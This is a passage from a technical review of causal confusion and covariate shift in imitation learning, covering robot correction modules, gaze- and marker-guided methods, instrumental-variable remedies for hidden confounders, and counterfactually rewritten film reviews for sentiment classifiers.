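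Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying with an intervention. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy was about to keep driving, and replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. Nothing in the scene required a stop, but the policy with plain history stopped in 40.88% of cases. The new policy stopped in 16.18%, so it still copied to some extent.

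Another of their comparisons suggests that predicting the change doesn't account for most of the improvement. When they trained the memory to predict the previous action itself, which should encourage copying, the policy still completed 47.0 runs, 13 more than with plain history and only five fewer than with the full method. Much of the benefit may come from keeping the current frame separate from the history, whatever the memory learns to predict.

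These results date from 2019 to 2022, and more recent policies vary in how much history they receive. As Guo and colleagues (2026) describe them, the large robot models they worked with take the current camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, but no earlier frames. This removes the easiest way to recover the previous action, but also any information that only earlier frames contain. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) give a robot arm's policy a short sequence of recent joint positions and image features. The policy outputs joint velocities, and the last velocity can be calculated from two successive joint positions, so the policy could still learn to copy. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) treat the number of recent frames as a setting to tune, and state that their remedy for causal confusion is not designed for the copycat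 problem.

### A correction module that relearns the whole task

Guo and colleagues found a related failure in a system for correcting robots at work. The robot's base model can be, for example, a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that maps images and an instruction to movements and is built on a pretrained vision-language model. The base model can bring a plug near a socket but often misses the hole. A human operator watches and takes over when the robot is about to fail. A small correction module learns from these takeovers while the base model stays unchanged, and the robot adds the module's output to the base model's action.

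The module's correct output is the operator's action minus the base action. The base action seems a natural input, since the module has to correct it. Suppose the operator moves the plug 7 mm to the right. The correct output is −3 mm if the base model commanded 10 mm and +3 mm if it commanded 4 mm. A module that receives the base action can get both cases right by computing 7 minus that action. The base action then cancels out when the correction is added to it, so the module has to learn the operator's entire 7 mm movement from the camera images.

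The proof takes a few lines. Let b be the base action, h the operator's action, o the images and joint positions, and Δ(b, o) the module's output. The module's error is

Δ(b, o) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, o)] − h

Let f(b, o) be the expression in square brackets, which is the action the robot carries out. The right-hand side is then the error of a policy f trained to reproduce the operator's action from the same inputs. Each module Δ corresponds to exactly one such policy f, with Δ = f − b, so the two learning problems have the same solutions whatever the training data. Training the module therefore amounts to behavioural cloning of the whole task, with a small network and a few takeovers, in the situations where a much larger model has failed.

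Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, but note that the base action is not an ordinary spurious cue, because changing it changes the module's correct output even though it has no effect on what the operator does. They add that no amount of data will remove the problem, because the shortcut is an exact solution.

The theorem does not fully support the paper's conclusion that confusion is "inevitable" once the module receives the base action. It compares the best solutions among all possible functions but does not show which one a small network will find. It would also apply without the base action if the module could infer that action from the images, which the base model also sees. A small module probably can't do this in practice, so withholding the base action may still help. The theorem also omits the training penalty on large corrections, which favours leaving the base action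 unchanged. The case for the remedy therefore depends on the experiments.

Guo and colleagues address this by giving the module only the length of the base action, which is how far the base model would move the robot in that step. They also change the training labels. Operators move slowly when they make fine adjustments, and a module trained on their raw actions would learn to move slowly too, so each label follows the operator's path at the base model's pace.

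They tested the method on a real robot arm that had to insert three types of plug into a power strip, ten times each. The base model, a VLA called π0.5, had trained on five hours of demonstrations and succeeded in 10.0% of attempts. With the correction module trained on two hours of takeovers, it succeeded in 53.3% (16 of 30). Retraining the whole base model on the same two hours with a version of DAgger gave a success rate of 20.0%.

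The socket test shows that the complete system works, but not that it works because the input is withheld. The researchers tested this in a second experiment by changing one part of the system at a time in a simulated task, where a robot had to place a soft thermal pad on a target area. Coverage is the overlap between the pad and the target, as a share of the area that the two cover together.

| Setting | Success | Coverage |
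|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| With corrections, base action withheld | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| With corrections, base action supplied | 40.0% | 50.9% |
| Base action withheld, operator's own pace in the labels | 77.5% | 47.3% |

When the module received the base action as an extra input, the robot succeeded less often than it did with no corrections at all. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and moved back and forth until time ran out. Coverage was still better than for the base model alone, so the module had learned something useful. Removing the adjusted labels also lowered success, by 17.5 points. The 55-point drop from adding a single input is hard to attribute to chance, even with few trials and only one task.

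### Telling the learner which features matter

Most of these remedies rely on someone knowing the cue in advance. Dai and colleagues show why the demonstrations alone may not reveal the cue, using a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl.

Let c be the cup's position along the table and b the bowl's, each measured from its average position in the demonstrations. The two objects always move together, so c = b in every demonstration. The right action is to reach to c. A linear policy reaches to w₁c + w₂b, and it fits every demonstration perfectly if w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) follow the cup, (0, 1) follow the bowl, and (0.5, 0.5) follow both equally. The usual formula for choosing among equally good solutions picks the smallest weights, which here are (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the cup is then placed at 10 cm and the bowl at −6 cm. The first policy reaches to the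 cup at 10 cm, the second reaches to the bowl at −6 cm, and the third reaches to 2 cm, where there is neither object.

If W is the right set of weights and V is any set of weights that gives zero on all the training inputs, then W + V fits the demonstrations as well as W. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Dai and colleagues say that this happens whenever the inputs are correlated, but the argument holds only if the inputs have an exact linear relationship. If the bowl's position varied even slightly relative to the cup's, enough error-free demonstrations would determine the weights. Real demonstrations contain errors, so a very large number could be needed.

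In one remedy, from Pfrommer and colleagues, the experimenter randomizes the starting state of each demonstration. A program then checks each feature in the first frame and keeps it if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's actions soon afterwards. Otherwise, it hides the feature from the policy. The program checks the first frame because features in later frames share a common history, which makes almost any two of them correlated.

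Pfrommer and colleagues tried this on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, with a coloured square in the corner of the image to show the previous action. The program hid the square and kept the features for the cart and pole. The resulting policy did nearly as well as one trained with the square painted over by hand. On Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, it also beat plain behavioural cloning but did not match the hand-made version, probably because the autoencoder had not separated the features cleanly. The demonstrator only has to start where the experimenter chooses, but someone must be able to set and record the starting state. For the cup and bowl, this would mean placing the two objects independently, which would by itself remove the correlation from the data.

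OREO, the 2021 method that hides whole objects at random during training, needs nothing extra from the demonstrator. As Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe it, an image-compression network assigns each region of the screen one of a fixed set of codes. The program treats regions with the same code as one object and hides them together. In their own tests on 15 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, OREO scored 11.3% higher on average than plain behavioural cloning. They left it out of their driving tests because it trained too slowly.

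GABRIL uses the demonstrator's gaze. An eye tracker records where the person looks while playing or driving. For each frame, a program makes a map that is bright where the person is looking and dimmer where they looked shortly before or after. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the network's internal activity to be strong in the bright areas and weak elsewhere. The finished policy doesn't need the eye tracker.

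With the previous action shown on the screen, GABRIL improved on plain behavioural cloning by an average of 27.1% across the 15 games, and by 32.7% when combined with an earlier gaze-based method. On the ordinary games, GABRIL alone gave a 13.0% improvement. Results varied widely between games. In DemonAttack, adding the previous action reduced the plain policy's score from 734 to 263, and using gaze raised it to 437. In RoadRunner, adding the previous action reduced the score from about 13,100 to 9,200, and using gaze recovered none of the loss. In simulated driving, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

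GABRIL relies on demonstrators not looking at spurious cues. This is more likely to hold in the games than in a real car, where a driver may well glance at a dashboard light. The demonstrators had to keep their eyes on a single monitor, and the researchers discarded recordings in which the person was distracted. Banayeeanzade and colleagues expect gaze to be harder to record around a real robot, where the person moves about. In the two games where they tested using less gaze data, though, GABRIL still performed reasonably well when only a fifth of the demonstrations included it.

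CIVIL asks the demonstrator to point out the causes directly. Before the demonstrations, the person sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, such as the cup and the coffee machine. During them, the person says what they are doing, for instance "pick up the cup". A camera tracks the markers, and a segmentation model, which finds named objects in video, locates whatever the person mentions. Training then has two stages:

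1. The program blanks out everything in the images except the relevant objects. A network learns to extract features from what remains, and a policy learns to predict the demonstrated actions from those features. Some of the features also have to match the positions of the markers.
2. Another network learns to produce the same features from the complete images. The robot can then work without markers, speech or blanked-out images.

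In one simulated test, a robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right side of the table in training. When the block was in the middle, a robot trained with CIVIL on 120 demonstrations almost always picked it up, while the five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from extra data, because CIVIL also trained on recordings of the block in other random positions, with its location marked but no actions. Plain behavioural cloning did not use these recordings.

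In a study that took the extra work into account, ten volunteers each had five minutes to teach a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine using markers and speech, and another five minutes to teach it without them. They gave about nine demonstrations with the markers and eleven without. Dai and colleagues then trained one policy on 13 of the marked demonstrations and another on 15 of the plain ones, about seven minutes of teaching in each case. The policy trained with CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests, against about 40% for plain behavioural cloning. Eight of the ten volunteers had worked with robots before, so other people might find it harder to decide what to mark. The choice matters because CIVIL's first stage blanks out any object that the teacher neither marks nor mentions. If the right action also depends on a warning light on the coffee machine, and the teacher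 forgets both the light and the machine, the policy cannot learn to respond to the light.

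## Causal error or covariate shift: the dispute and the case of hidden causes

De Haan and colleagues proved that a policy can withstand every change in its situations only if it gets p(action | do(situation)) right. Spencer and colleagues reply that in the 2019 experiments this distribution is the same as p(action | situation), which any recording of the expert provides.

In the example of the driver with a brake light on the dashboard, braking is common when the light is on, but switching the light on by hand wouldn't make the driver brake. For the light alone, then, the probability of braking differs between seeing the light on and setting it on. But a policy also sees the road. When a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, the driver brakes, and would do the same if someone else had switched the light off. Seeing and setting give the same probability for each complete situation because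 the image shows everything that influences the driver. In the earlier example of 1,000 frames, the first frame of each of the five stops shows a pedestrian with the light off, and the driver brakes in all five. The recording therefore shows the correct action in these frames, and a policy that reproduced it without error would have to use the pedestrian.

Plain behavioural cloning would therefore succeed with unlimited demonstrations covering every situation, provided the model could represent the expert's rule. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the real fault is too little data or too limited a model. Either one leaves some error, spread unevenly across situations. The policy that follows the light is wrong whenever it has to begin a stop, and feedback from its own actions then makes the error worse.

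### Three regimes and their bounds

The damage a small error does depends on the task, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the model can represent the expert's rule, so enough data will remove the error. In the other two, it can't, so some error rate ε remains. In the hard regime, the policy can reach situations that the expert never visited. In the intermediate "Goldilocks" regime, the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, so none is more than C times as common in the policy's runs as in the demonstrations.

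The bounds limit the extra cost over T steps. They also depend on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is 1. The table gives the bounds for 100 steps, an error rate of 1%, u = 1 and C = 5.

| Regime | Plain cloning | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Error tends to 0 with more data | None needed |
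| Goldilocks | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε: 5 mistakes | Simulator correction, uTε: 1 mistake |
| Hard | T²ε: 100 mistakes | Expert queries (DAgger), uTε: 1 mistake |

DAgger loses its advantage when mistakes are irreversible. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T, and uTε is again 100.

The simulator correction, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), uses the existing demonstrations and an accurate simulator, and needs no further input from the expert. In its simplest version, the policy acts in the simulator, and a program estimates how often each situation occurs there relative to the demonstrations. The policy then retrains on the demonstrations, with each example weighted by this ratio. The cycle repeats because the retrained policy reaches different situations.

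Suppose frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off make up 0.5% of the demonstrations but 20% of the policy's own runs. Weighting those frames by 40 raises the error of the light-following rule from 1% to at least 20%, so training no longer favours it. But weighting can't supply frames that are missing from the demonstrations. A car that fails to brake soon gets closer to the pedestrian than the expert ever did at that speed, which puts the problem in the hard regime.

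### Plain cloning on the standard benchmarks

Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning already solved most of the usual test tasks, so they did not show ALICE improving on it. They gave cloning 25 demonstrations per task and averaged the results over seven training runs. They also repeated most of the tests with the previous action added to the input, much as de Haan and colleagues had done.

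| Task | Expert | Plain cloning | Cloning with the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

On MountainCar, one of the tasks in the 2019 study, adding the previous action as an input did no harm. Spencer and colleagues say they also got reasonable results when they repeated experiments from that study with better optimisation and different models. This is good evidence that the training set-up matters a great deal. But it doesn't rule the problem out, since the extra input lowered scores by about 900 points on Walker2d and 430 on Ant, though results on both tasks varied widely between runs.

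Later theory also makes plain cloning look better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Added up over a demonstration, this loss measures how probable the expert's whole sequence of actions is under the policy, whereas the older analysis counts wrong steps one by one. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model can represent the expert's rule, and the model uses the same parameters at every step. For a given number of demonstrations, the upper bound on the shortfall then grows in proportion to T, and DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions. If each step has its own parameters, the shortfall can still grow with T². Foster and colleagues accept that cloning is probably unstable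 in practice, and say existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

The objection's weak point is that it requires demonstrations covering every situation. Real demonstrations never do, and collecting more of the same kind may not help. In Dai and colleagues' example, a cup always stands next to a bowl, so more such demonstrations would not show which of the two the expert is reaching for. Somebody has to know or find out, and that is a question about causes even though the camera records everything. If the policy fails when the cup later stands elsewhere, that failure is also covariate shift, so both diagnoses can apply.

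Spencer and colleagues concede that the problem is causal in one case, when a confounder is missing from the recording. Cloning can then fail no matter how much data there is.

### A drone in the wind

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a hidden cause of this kind. Choudhury and Bagnell worked on both this paper and the 2021 critique, and the new paper repeats that the 2019 experiments contain no confounder. In its example, a pilot tries to fly a drone in a straight line on a windy day. The recording contains the drone's position and movements, but not the wind. A gust that has pushed the drone to the left is often still blowing a moment later, so in the data the drone tends to move further left when it is already on the left. A clone learns some of this drift as though the pilot had intended it.

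A small invented model shows the size of the effect. Let sₜ be the drone's distance from the line at step t and aₜ its movement. The pilot tries to remove half the distance at each step, and every gust u lasts for two steps:

aₜ = −0.5sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

The gusts are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The gust uₜ₋₁ is part of both the movement aₜ and the position sₜ, because it also affected the previous movement. The position has a variance of 4, and its covariance with the wind in aₜ is 1. Regressing movement on position therefore gives a slope of −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25, so the clone corrects half as strongly as the pilot. In the same wind, the clone's mean squared distance from the line is 8, compared with 4 for the pilot.

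More data would only make the estimate of −0.25 more precise. Testing on held-out recordings wouldn't expose the error either, because the clone predicts the recorded movements better than the pilot's own rule does, with a mean squared error of 1.75 against 2. Here p(action | situation) and p(action | do(situation)) do differ. If someone placed the drone at a distance s from the line, the pilot's average correction would be −0.5s.

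The remedy comes from econometrics and uses an instrument, which is a variable that affects the input, is independent of the hidden disturbance, and affects the output only through the input. The drone's previous position, sₜ₋₁, meets all three conditions. It helps to determine the present position, but it can't depend on gusts that came later. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) points out that the order of events therefore supplies an instrument, so researchers don't need to look for one elsewhere.

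The method compares how the movement aₜ and the present position sₜ each vary with the previous position sₜ₋₁. In the example, sₜ₋₁ has a covariance of −1.5 with aₜ and 3 with sₜ. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.5, the coefficient in the pilot's rule.

Swamy and colleagues give two algorithms for nonlinear cases. DoubIL first clones the expert in the ordinary way, then runs this clone in a simulator to take a fresh step from each recorded state. The simulated state is unaffected by the particular gusts that influenced the next recorded action, so a second policy can safely learn to predict that action from it. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains an adversary to predict the policy's errors from the previous state, and adjusts the policy until the adversary can't. On a simulated moon landing and two simulated robots, both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions better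 than cloning did. With enough data, they also came close to the expert's performance on the robots.

Comparing the two kinds of policy also tests for hidden disturbances. If a clone and an instrument-based policy still differ after training on a large dataset, such disturbances are probably present, and they have the most influence in the states where the policies differ most. In the drone example, the difference is 0.25s, which equals the average wind at distance s.

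The method assumes that the disturbance adds to the action. If gusts last longer, the instrument has to come from further back, where it is less correlated with the present position. In the example, this correlation is 0.75 one step back and 0.375 two steps back, and it halves with every further step. The performance guarantee also still contains T², because removing the wind from the training data does not remove the feedback from the policy's own mistakes.

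### When imitation is possible at all

The pilot in this example doesn't respond to the wind. The problem is harder if the expert acts on something that the learner can't see. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of motorway traffic filmed from above. The film shows the speeds and positions of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind relies on.

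They reduce this to a model in which the visible traffic Z and the light L are each 0 or 1, and the right action is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The light is on half the time whatever the traffic is doing, so on film, which doesn't show the light, the expert's actions look like coin tosses. A clone that reproduces the frequencies of those actions perfectly is right half the time, while the expert is always right.

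Zhang and colleagues call an expert's performance imitable if the recording and a causal diagram are enough to find a policy that does as well as the expert in every world consistent with the diagram. Performance is always imitable when learner and expert have the same inputs, a result that Spencer and colleagues cite in support of their objection. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the inputs differ, performance is imitable if and only if some set of recorded inputs blocks every path between the action and the reward except the effects of the action itself. The traffic example fails this condition because the tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward. If the light affected only the action, cloning from speed and position would be enough.

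The condition also shows when an extra input is harmful. In another version of the example, the film shows whether a car on the left is braking. That car responds to the same tail light, so its braking helps to predict what the expert does. It also responds to the weather, which the film doesn't record and which affects the reward. A policy that uses the left-hand car therefore lets the weather influence its speed, unlike the expert. In a test based on real traffic recordings, the policy without this input matched the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly (a distance of 0.0018), while the policy with it had a distance of 0.2937.

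If no suitable set of inputs exists, imitation may still be possible using the recorded probabilities. One way is to find a recorded variable that carries the action's entire effect on the reward, then choose a policy that reproduces that variable's distribution. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to series of actions, where each action may need different inputs. In one example, the policy can choose its first action without any inputs but needs an observation for the second.

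In March 2026, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested the choice of inputs on much longer tasks. A simulated four-legged "ant" has to walk through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In a second task, a simulated humanoid walks through a maze during earth tremors, and the learner has a vibration sensor in place of the body's true velocity. The causal diagram identifies the compass and the vibration sensor as inputs to leave out. The researchers trained each method with and without them, then changed the wind or the tremors. SQIL, one of the methods, is a form of reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the learner's own. These are the percentages of successful runs:

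| Maze | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, sensor left out | SQIL, all inputs | SQIL, sensor left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 24.7 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |

In the ant mazes, no policy that used the compass reached the goal. But when the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, policies trained by reinforcement learning did about as well with the compass as without it, so an evaluation under training conditions would not have revealed the problem.

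The mazes also support Spencer and colleagues' point about feedback. With the right inputs, cloning achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze but 71% in the large one, where it drifted off course and could not recover. SQIL, which practises in the maze, did better in three of the four mazes. A policy can suffer from both causal error and covariate shift, and correcting one does not correct the other. The comparison favours the causal methods in one respect, because the researchers had built the mazes and could supply the correct causal diagram.

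### Hidden knowledge and noisy measurements

Many tasks involve both information that only the expert has and a disturbance that nobody observes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline pricing. Experts who set profit margins know about seasonal demand and upcoming events, which the dataset leaves out. Actual ticket prices also depend on operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin.

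A learner can partly infer the season from past prices, much as a driver who misses a stop sign can infer it from other cars slowing down. This is a reason to give the policy its history, but past prices also reflect unseen costs that may still affect today's price. DML-IL addresses this by using only the history up to k steps ago as an instrument, where k is large enough that the costs from that period no longer affect today's price. A model learns to generate what might have happened since then, and the policy trains on these generated histories.

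In their ICLR 2026 paper, Shao and colleagues tested this on simulated ticket sales and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps. In ticket sales, plain cloning did little better than a random policy, and adding history made hardly any difference. ResiduIL, which deals with the disturbance but not the expert's private knowledge, did better, and DML-IL did best. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the disturbance lasted longer, and when it lasted 20 steps, the two methods' results on ticket sales were close. DML-IL needs an upper limit on k, which generally can't be confirmed from data. It also assumes the disturbance is additive, so Shao and colleagues advise against using it in healthcare.

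Medical records raise a related problem, because they often contain inaccurate measurements of the condition the doctor was responding to, and the errors differ between hospitals. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) proposes CausIL for this case, which estimates what the doctor would do if a patient's current vital signs took given values while the hidden condition kept its usual distribution among all patients.

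Suppose a doctor gives patients with low blood pressure stronger treatment only if their lactate, a sign of poor circulation, is high. The records contain an unreliable lactate reading. Among low-pressure patients whose earlier vital signs were poor, 74% have a high reading and 90% get the stronger treatment. Among the other low-pressure patients, both figures are 50%. Across all patients, 38% have a high reading. If we plot treatment rate against the share of high readings for the two low-pressure groups, a straight line through the two points gives a treatment rate of 30% at 38%. In this invented example, 30% is exactly the share of all patients whose lactate is truly high. The calculation works without the true lactate or the test's error rate because the earlier vital signs and the reading are two separate indications of the same hidden condition. The reading's errors must not depend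 on the vital signs, and the earlier vital signs must not influence the doctor directly.

Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on real vital signs from intensive care, with simulated doctors' decisions. When they changed the measurement error between training and testing, cloning that used the reading became much less accurate, while CausIL stayed stable.

That stability can lead to worse decisions at the original hospital. In the example, CausIL would withhold the stronger treatment from everyone with low blood pressure, because the rate of 30% is below half. But if 80% of low-pressure patients at the original hospital have high lactate, withholding it is wrong for most of them, and cloning from blood pressure alone would be right for 80%. CausIL is the better choice only if the link between blood pressure and lactate is likely to change.

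### What to record

If the problem is covariate shift, developers need examples from the situations the policy gets into. They can ask the expert to demonstrate recoveries from mistakes, vary the starting conditions, or have the expert label situations from the policy's own runs. With a good simulator, they may only need to reweight the existing demonstrations, as long as these include the rare situations at all. A larger or better-trained model is worth trying first, since that was enough on several of the benchmarks.

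If a cause is hidden, more demonstrations of the same kind won't help, and the priority is to record what the expert saw. In the traffic example, that means a camera in the car that captures the tail light. For the drone, it may be enough to log the pilot's commands as well as the drone's movements, because the wind acts directly only on the movements. Where the cause can't be recorded, developers should keep complete sequences in order, so that earlier states can serve as instruments. They should also take a second, independent measurement of anything they can't measure well. Finally, they need test runs in different conditions, such as another hospital or a day with a different wind, because a policy that relies on a disturbed sensor can look good until the disturbance changes.

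## Film reviews rewritten to flip their verdict

Most people who read a film review can point to the words that make it favourable or unfavourable, whereas it is hard to record why a driver braked. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) relied on readers' ability to identify these words in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to rewrite reviews to change the verdict and as little else as possible, then trained classifiers on the originals and rewrites together. Those classifiers were small by present standards, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

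### A causal definition of spuriousness

The classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. In the reviews that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton used, the word "horror" is more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, so both words help to predict the verdict. Ordinary statistics can't show what is wrong with using them, because it only measures how well a feature predicts the label.

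The 2019 study defines a spurious correlation as one that comes from confounding, where intervening on either the feature or the label would not affect the other. If a review calls a horror film tedious, replacing "horror" with "romance" still leaves the review negative, but replacing "tedious" with "gripping" may change the verdict.

De Haan and colleagues could hide a feature by multiplying it by zero. No program could separate a review's opinion from its other features in this way, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people rewrite reviews to flip their verdicts.

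### How the editors worked

The researchers took 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, from a public collection of IMDb film reviews. They left out the longest fifth of the collection to keep the editing manageable. Two workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then revised each review. Their instructions were to make the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Without the last instruction, a worker could have written a new review about a different kind of film, changing the genre along with the verdict.

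Many edits only replaced an adjective, but others were more inventive. One editor changed the claim that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another made a compliment sarcastic by putting "thriller-drama" in quotation marks. A third changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a scene in a sports film, and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

The researchers read all the revisions and rejected about 2%. They had no acceptable revision for 60 reviews and kept one revision of each of the others, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and were paid $0.65 for it. The project cost $10,778 in total, including similar edits to sentence pairs for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

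Two people editing the same review often changed different words. On average, both editors changed only 25.5% of the positions that either one changed. This overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. There are usually several ways to reverse a verdict, so an edit identifies some words that matter but doesn't show that the remaining words are irrelevant.

### Scores on originals and revisions

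The study compared five kinds of classifier, and the table gives the percentage accuracy of three. The linear classifier adds up a weight for each word, while the recurrent network processes the words in order. BERT is a larger network that was trained on a great deal of general text before it was given any reviews.

| Training reviews | Linear, originals | Linear, revisions | Recurrent, originals | Recurrent, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
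|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revisions | 87.8 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

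The recurrent network trained on originals did little better than guessing on the revisions. When trained only on revisions, it did poorly on originals, because the unedited text now went with the opposite label. When trained on both, it did well on both. More originals were a poor substitute for revisions. Training on 19,000 originals raised the network's accuracy on revisions only to 68.0%, and adding the 1,700 revisions raised it to 79.5%.

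BERT's accuracy fell much less, dropping 5.2 points between originals and revisions, compared with 23.6 for the recurrent network. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the spurious patterns may not have held in the much larger body of text from which BERT had already learned. Training on revisions still helped BERT, but it slightly reduced its accuracy on originals. With 3,400 training reviews in each case, BERT scored 88.5% on originals when half were revisions and 90.2% when none were.

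The scores on revisions probably overstate how well the classifiers trained on revisions perform. The same pool of workers wrote both the training and the test revisions, and they favoured certain words. The words they inserted most often to make a review positive included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". A BERT model could tell revisions from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so the revisions have a recognisable style.

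### What happened to the genre words

The revisions work like the flipped copies described earlier. Editors don't need to remove "horror" to flip a verdict, so once the revisions are added, the word appears equally often with each verdict. The association between "tedious" and negative reviews doesn't cancel out, because editors have to remove or contradict the word to make a review positive.

The linear classifier's weights changed in line with this reasoning. When it was trained on the original reviews alone, "horror", "script" and "minutes" were among its strongest signs of a negative review, and "romantic", "lives" and "my" among its strongest signs of a positive one. These words lost their influence when it was trained on the originals and revisions together.

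The researchers also measured how well the unedited text predicts the verdict. They deleted from the original training reviews the passages that editors had changed, leaving text compatible with either verdict. When trained on the remaining text, the recurrent network still classified 60.2% of complete original reviews correctly, the linear classifier 57.8%, and BERT 49.2%, which is no better than chance.

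### Reviews of other things

A cue that depends on film genres should be little help in judging opinions about kitchen appliances, so the researchers tested the film-review classifiers on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews of businesses. In 14 of 15 comparisons, classifiers trained on 1,700 original film reviews and their revisions were more accurate than those trained on 3,400 originals.

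These test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a classifier that happened to favour the more common label could score higher. In the follow-up study on why the method works, Kaushik and colleagues repeated the tests with equal numbers. The table shows how many percentage points the mixed set added in each version of the tests.

| Test text | Recurrent, first tests | Recurrent, equal labels | BERT, first tests | BERT, equal labels |
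|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 16.8 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Twitter | 13.4 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Yelp | 8.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

The mixed set was still better every time, but most of the gains were smaller. The follow-up also used a different version of the recurrent network, so the equal labels may not account for the whole change in its results.

### Replacing words with noise

In the follow-up's linear model, measurement error in the causal feature shifts weight to the non-causal one, and error in the non-causal feature shifts some of it back. The next table shows these effects with every coefficient and variance set to 1, starting from a causal feature that already has some measurement error. Extra noise, also with variance 1, affects only the training data. At the new source, the two features are no longer correlated. The last two columns give the mean squared error, excluding the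 part no rule could avoid.

| Extra noise in training | Weight on causal feature | Weight on non-causal feature | Error, same source | Error, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| In the causal feature | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| In the non-causal feature | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Noise in either the causal or the non-causal feature makes predictions worse at the original source. At the new source, noise in the causal feature harms predictions much more, while noise in the non-causal feature improves them.

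This suggests a way to check whether editors really change the causes. The researchers replaced either the edited or the unedited words of the original training reviews with random words, then trained classifiers on the result. If the edited words are the causes, replacing them should reduce accuracy on film reviews and reduce it even more elsewhere. Replacing the unedited words should reduce accuracy on film reviews but do less harm elsewhere, or even some good. If the edited words are no more causal than the rest, there is no reason to expect this contrast. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

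| Classifier and test | No noise | All edited words replaced | All unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, original film reviews | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| Linear, revised film reviews | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 |
| Linear, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT, original film reviews | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, revised film reviews | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

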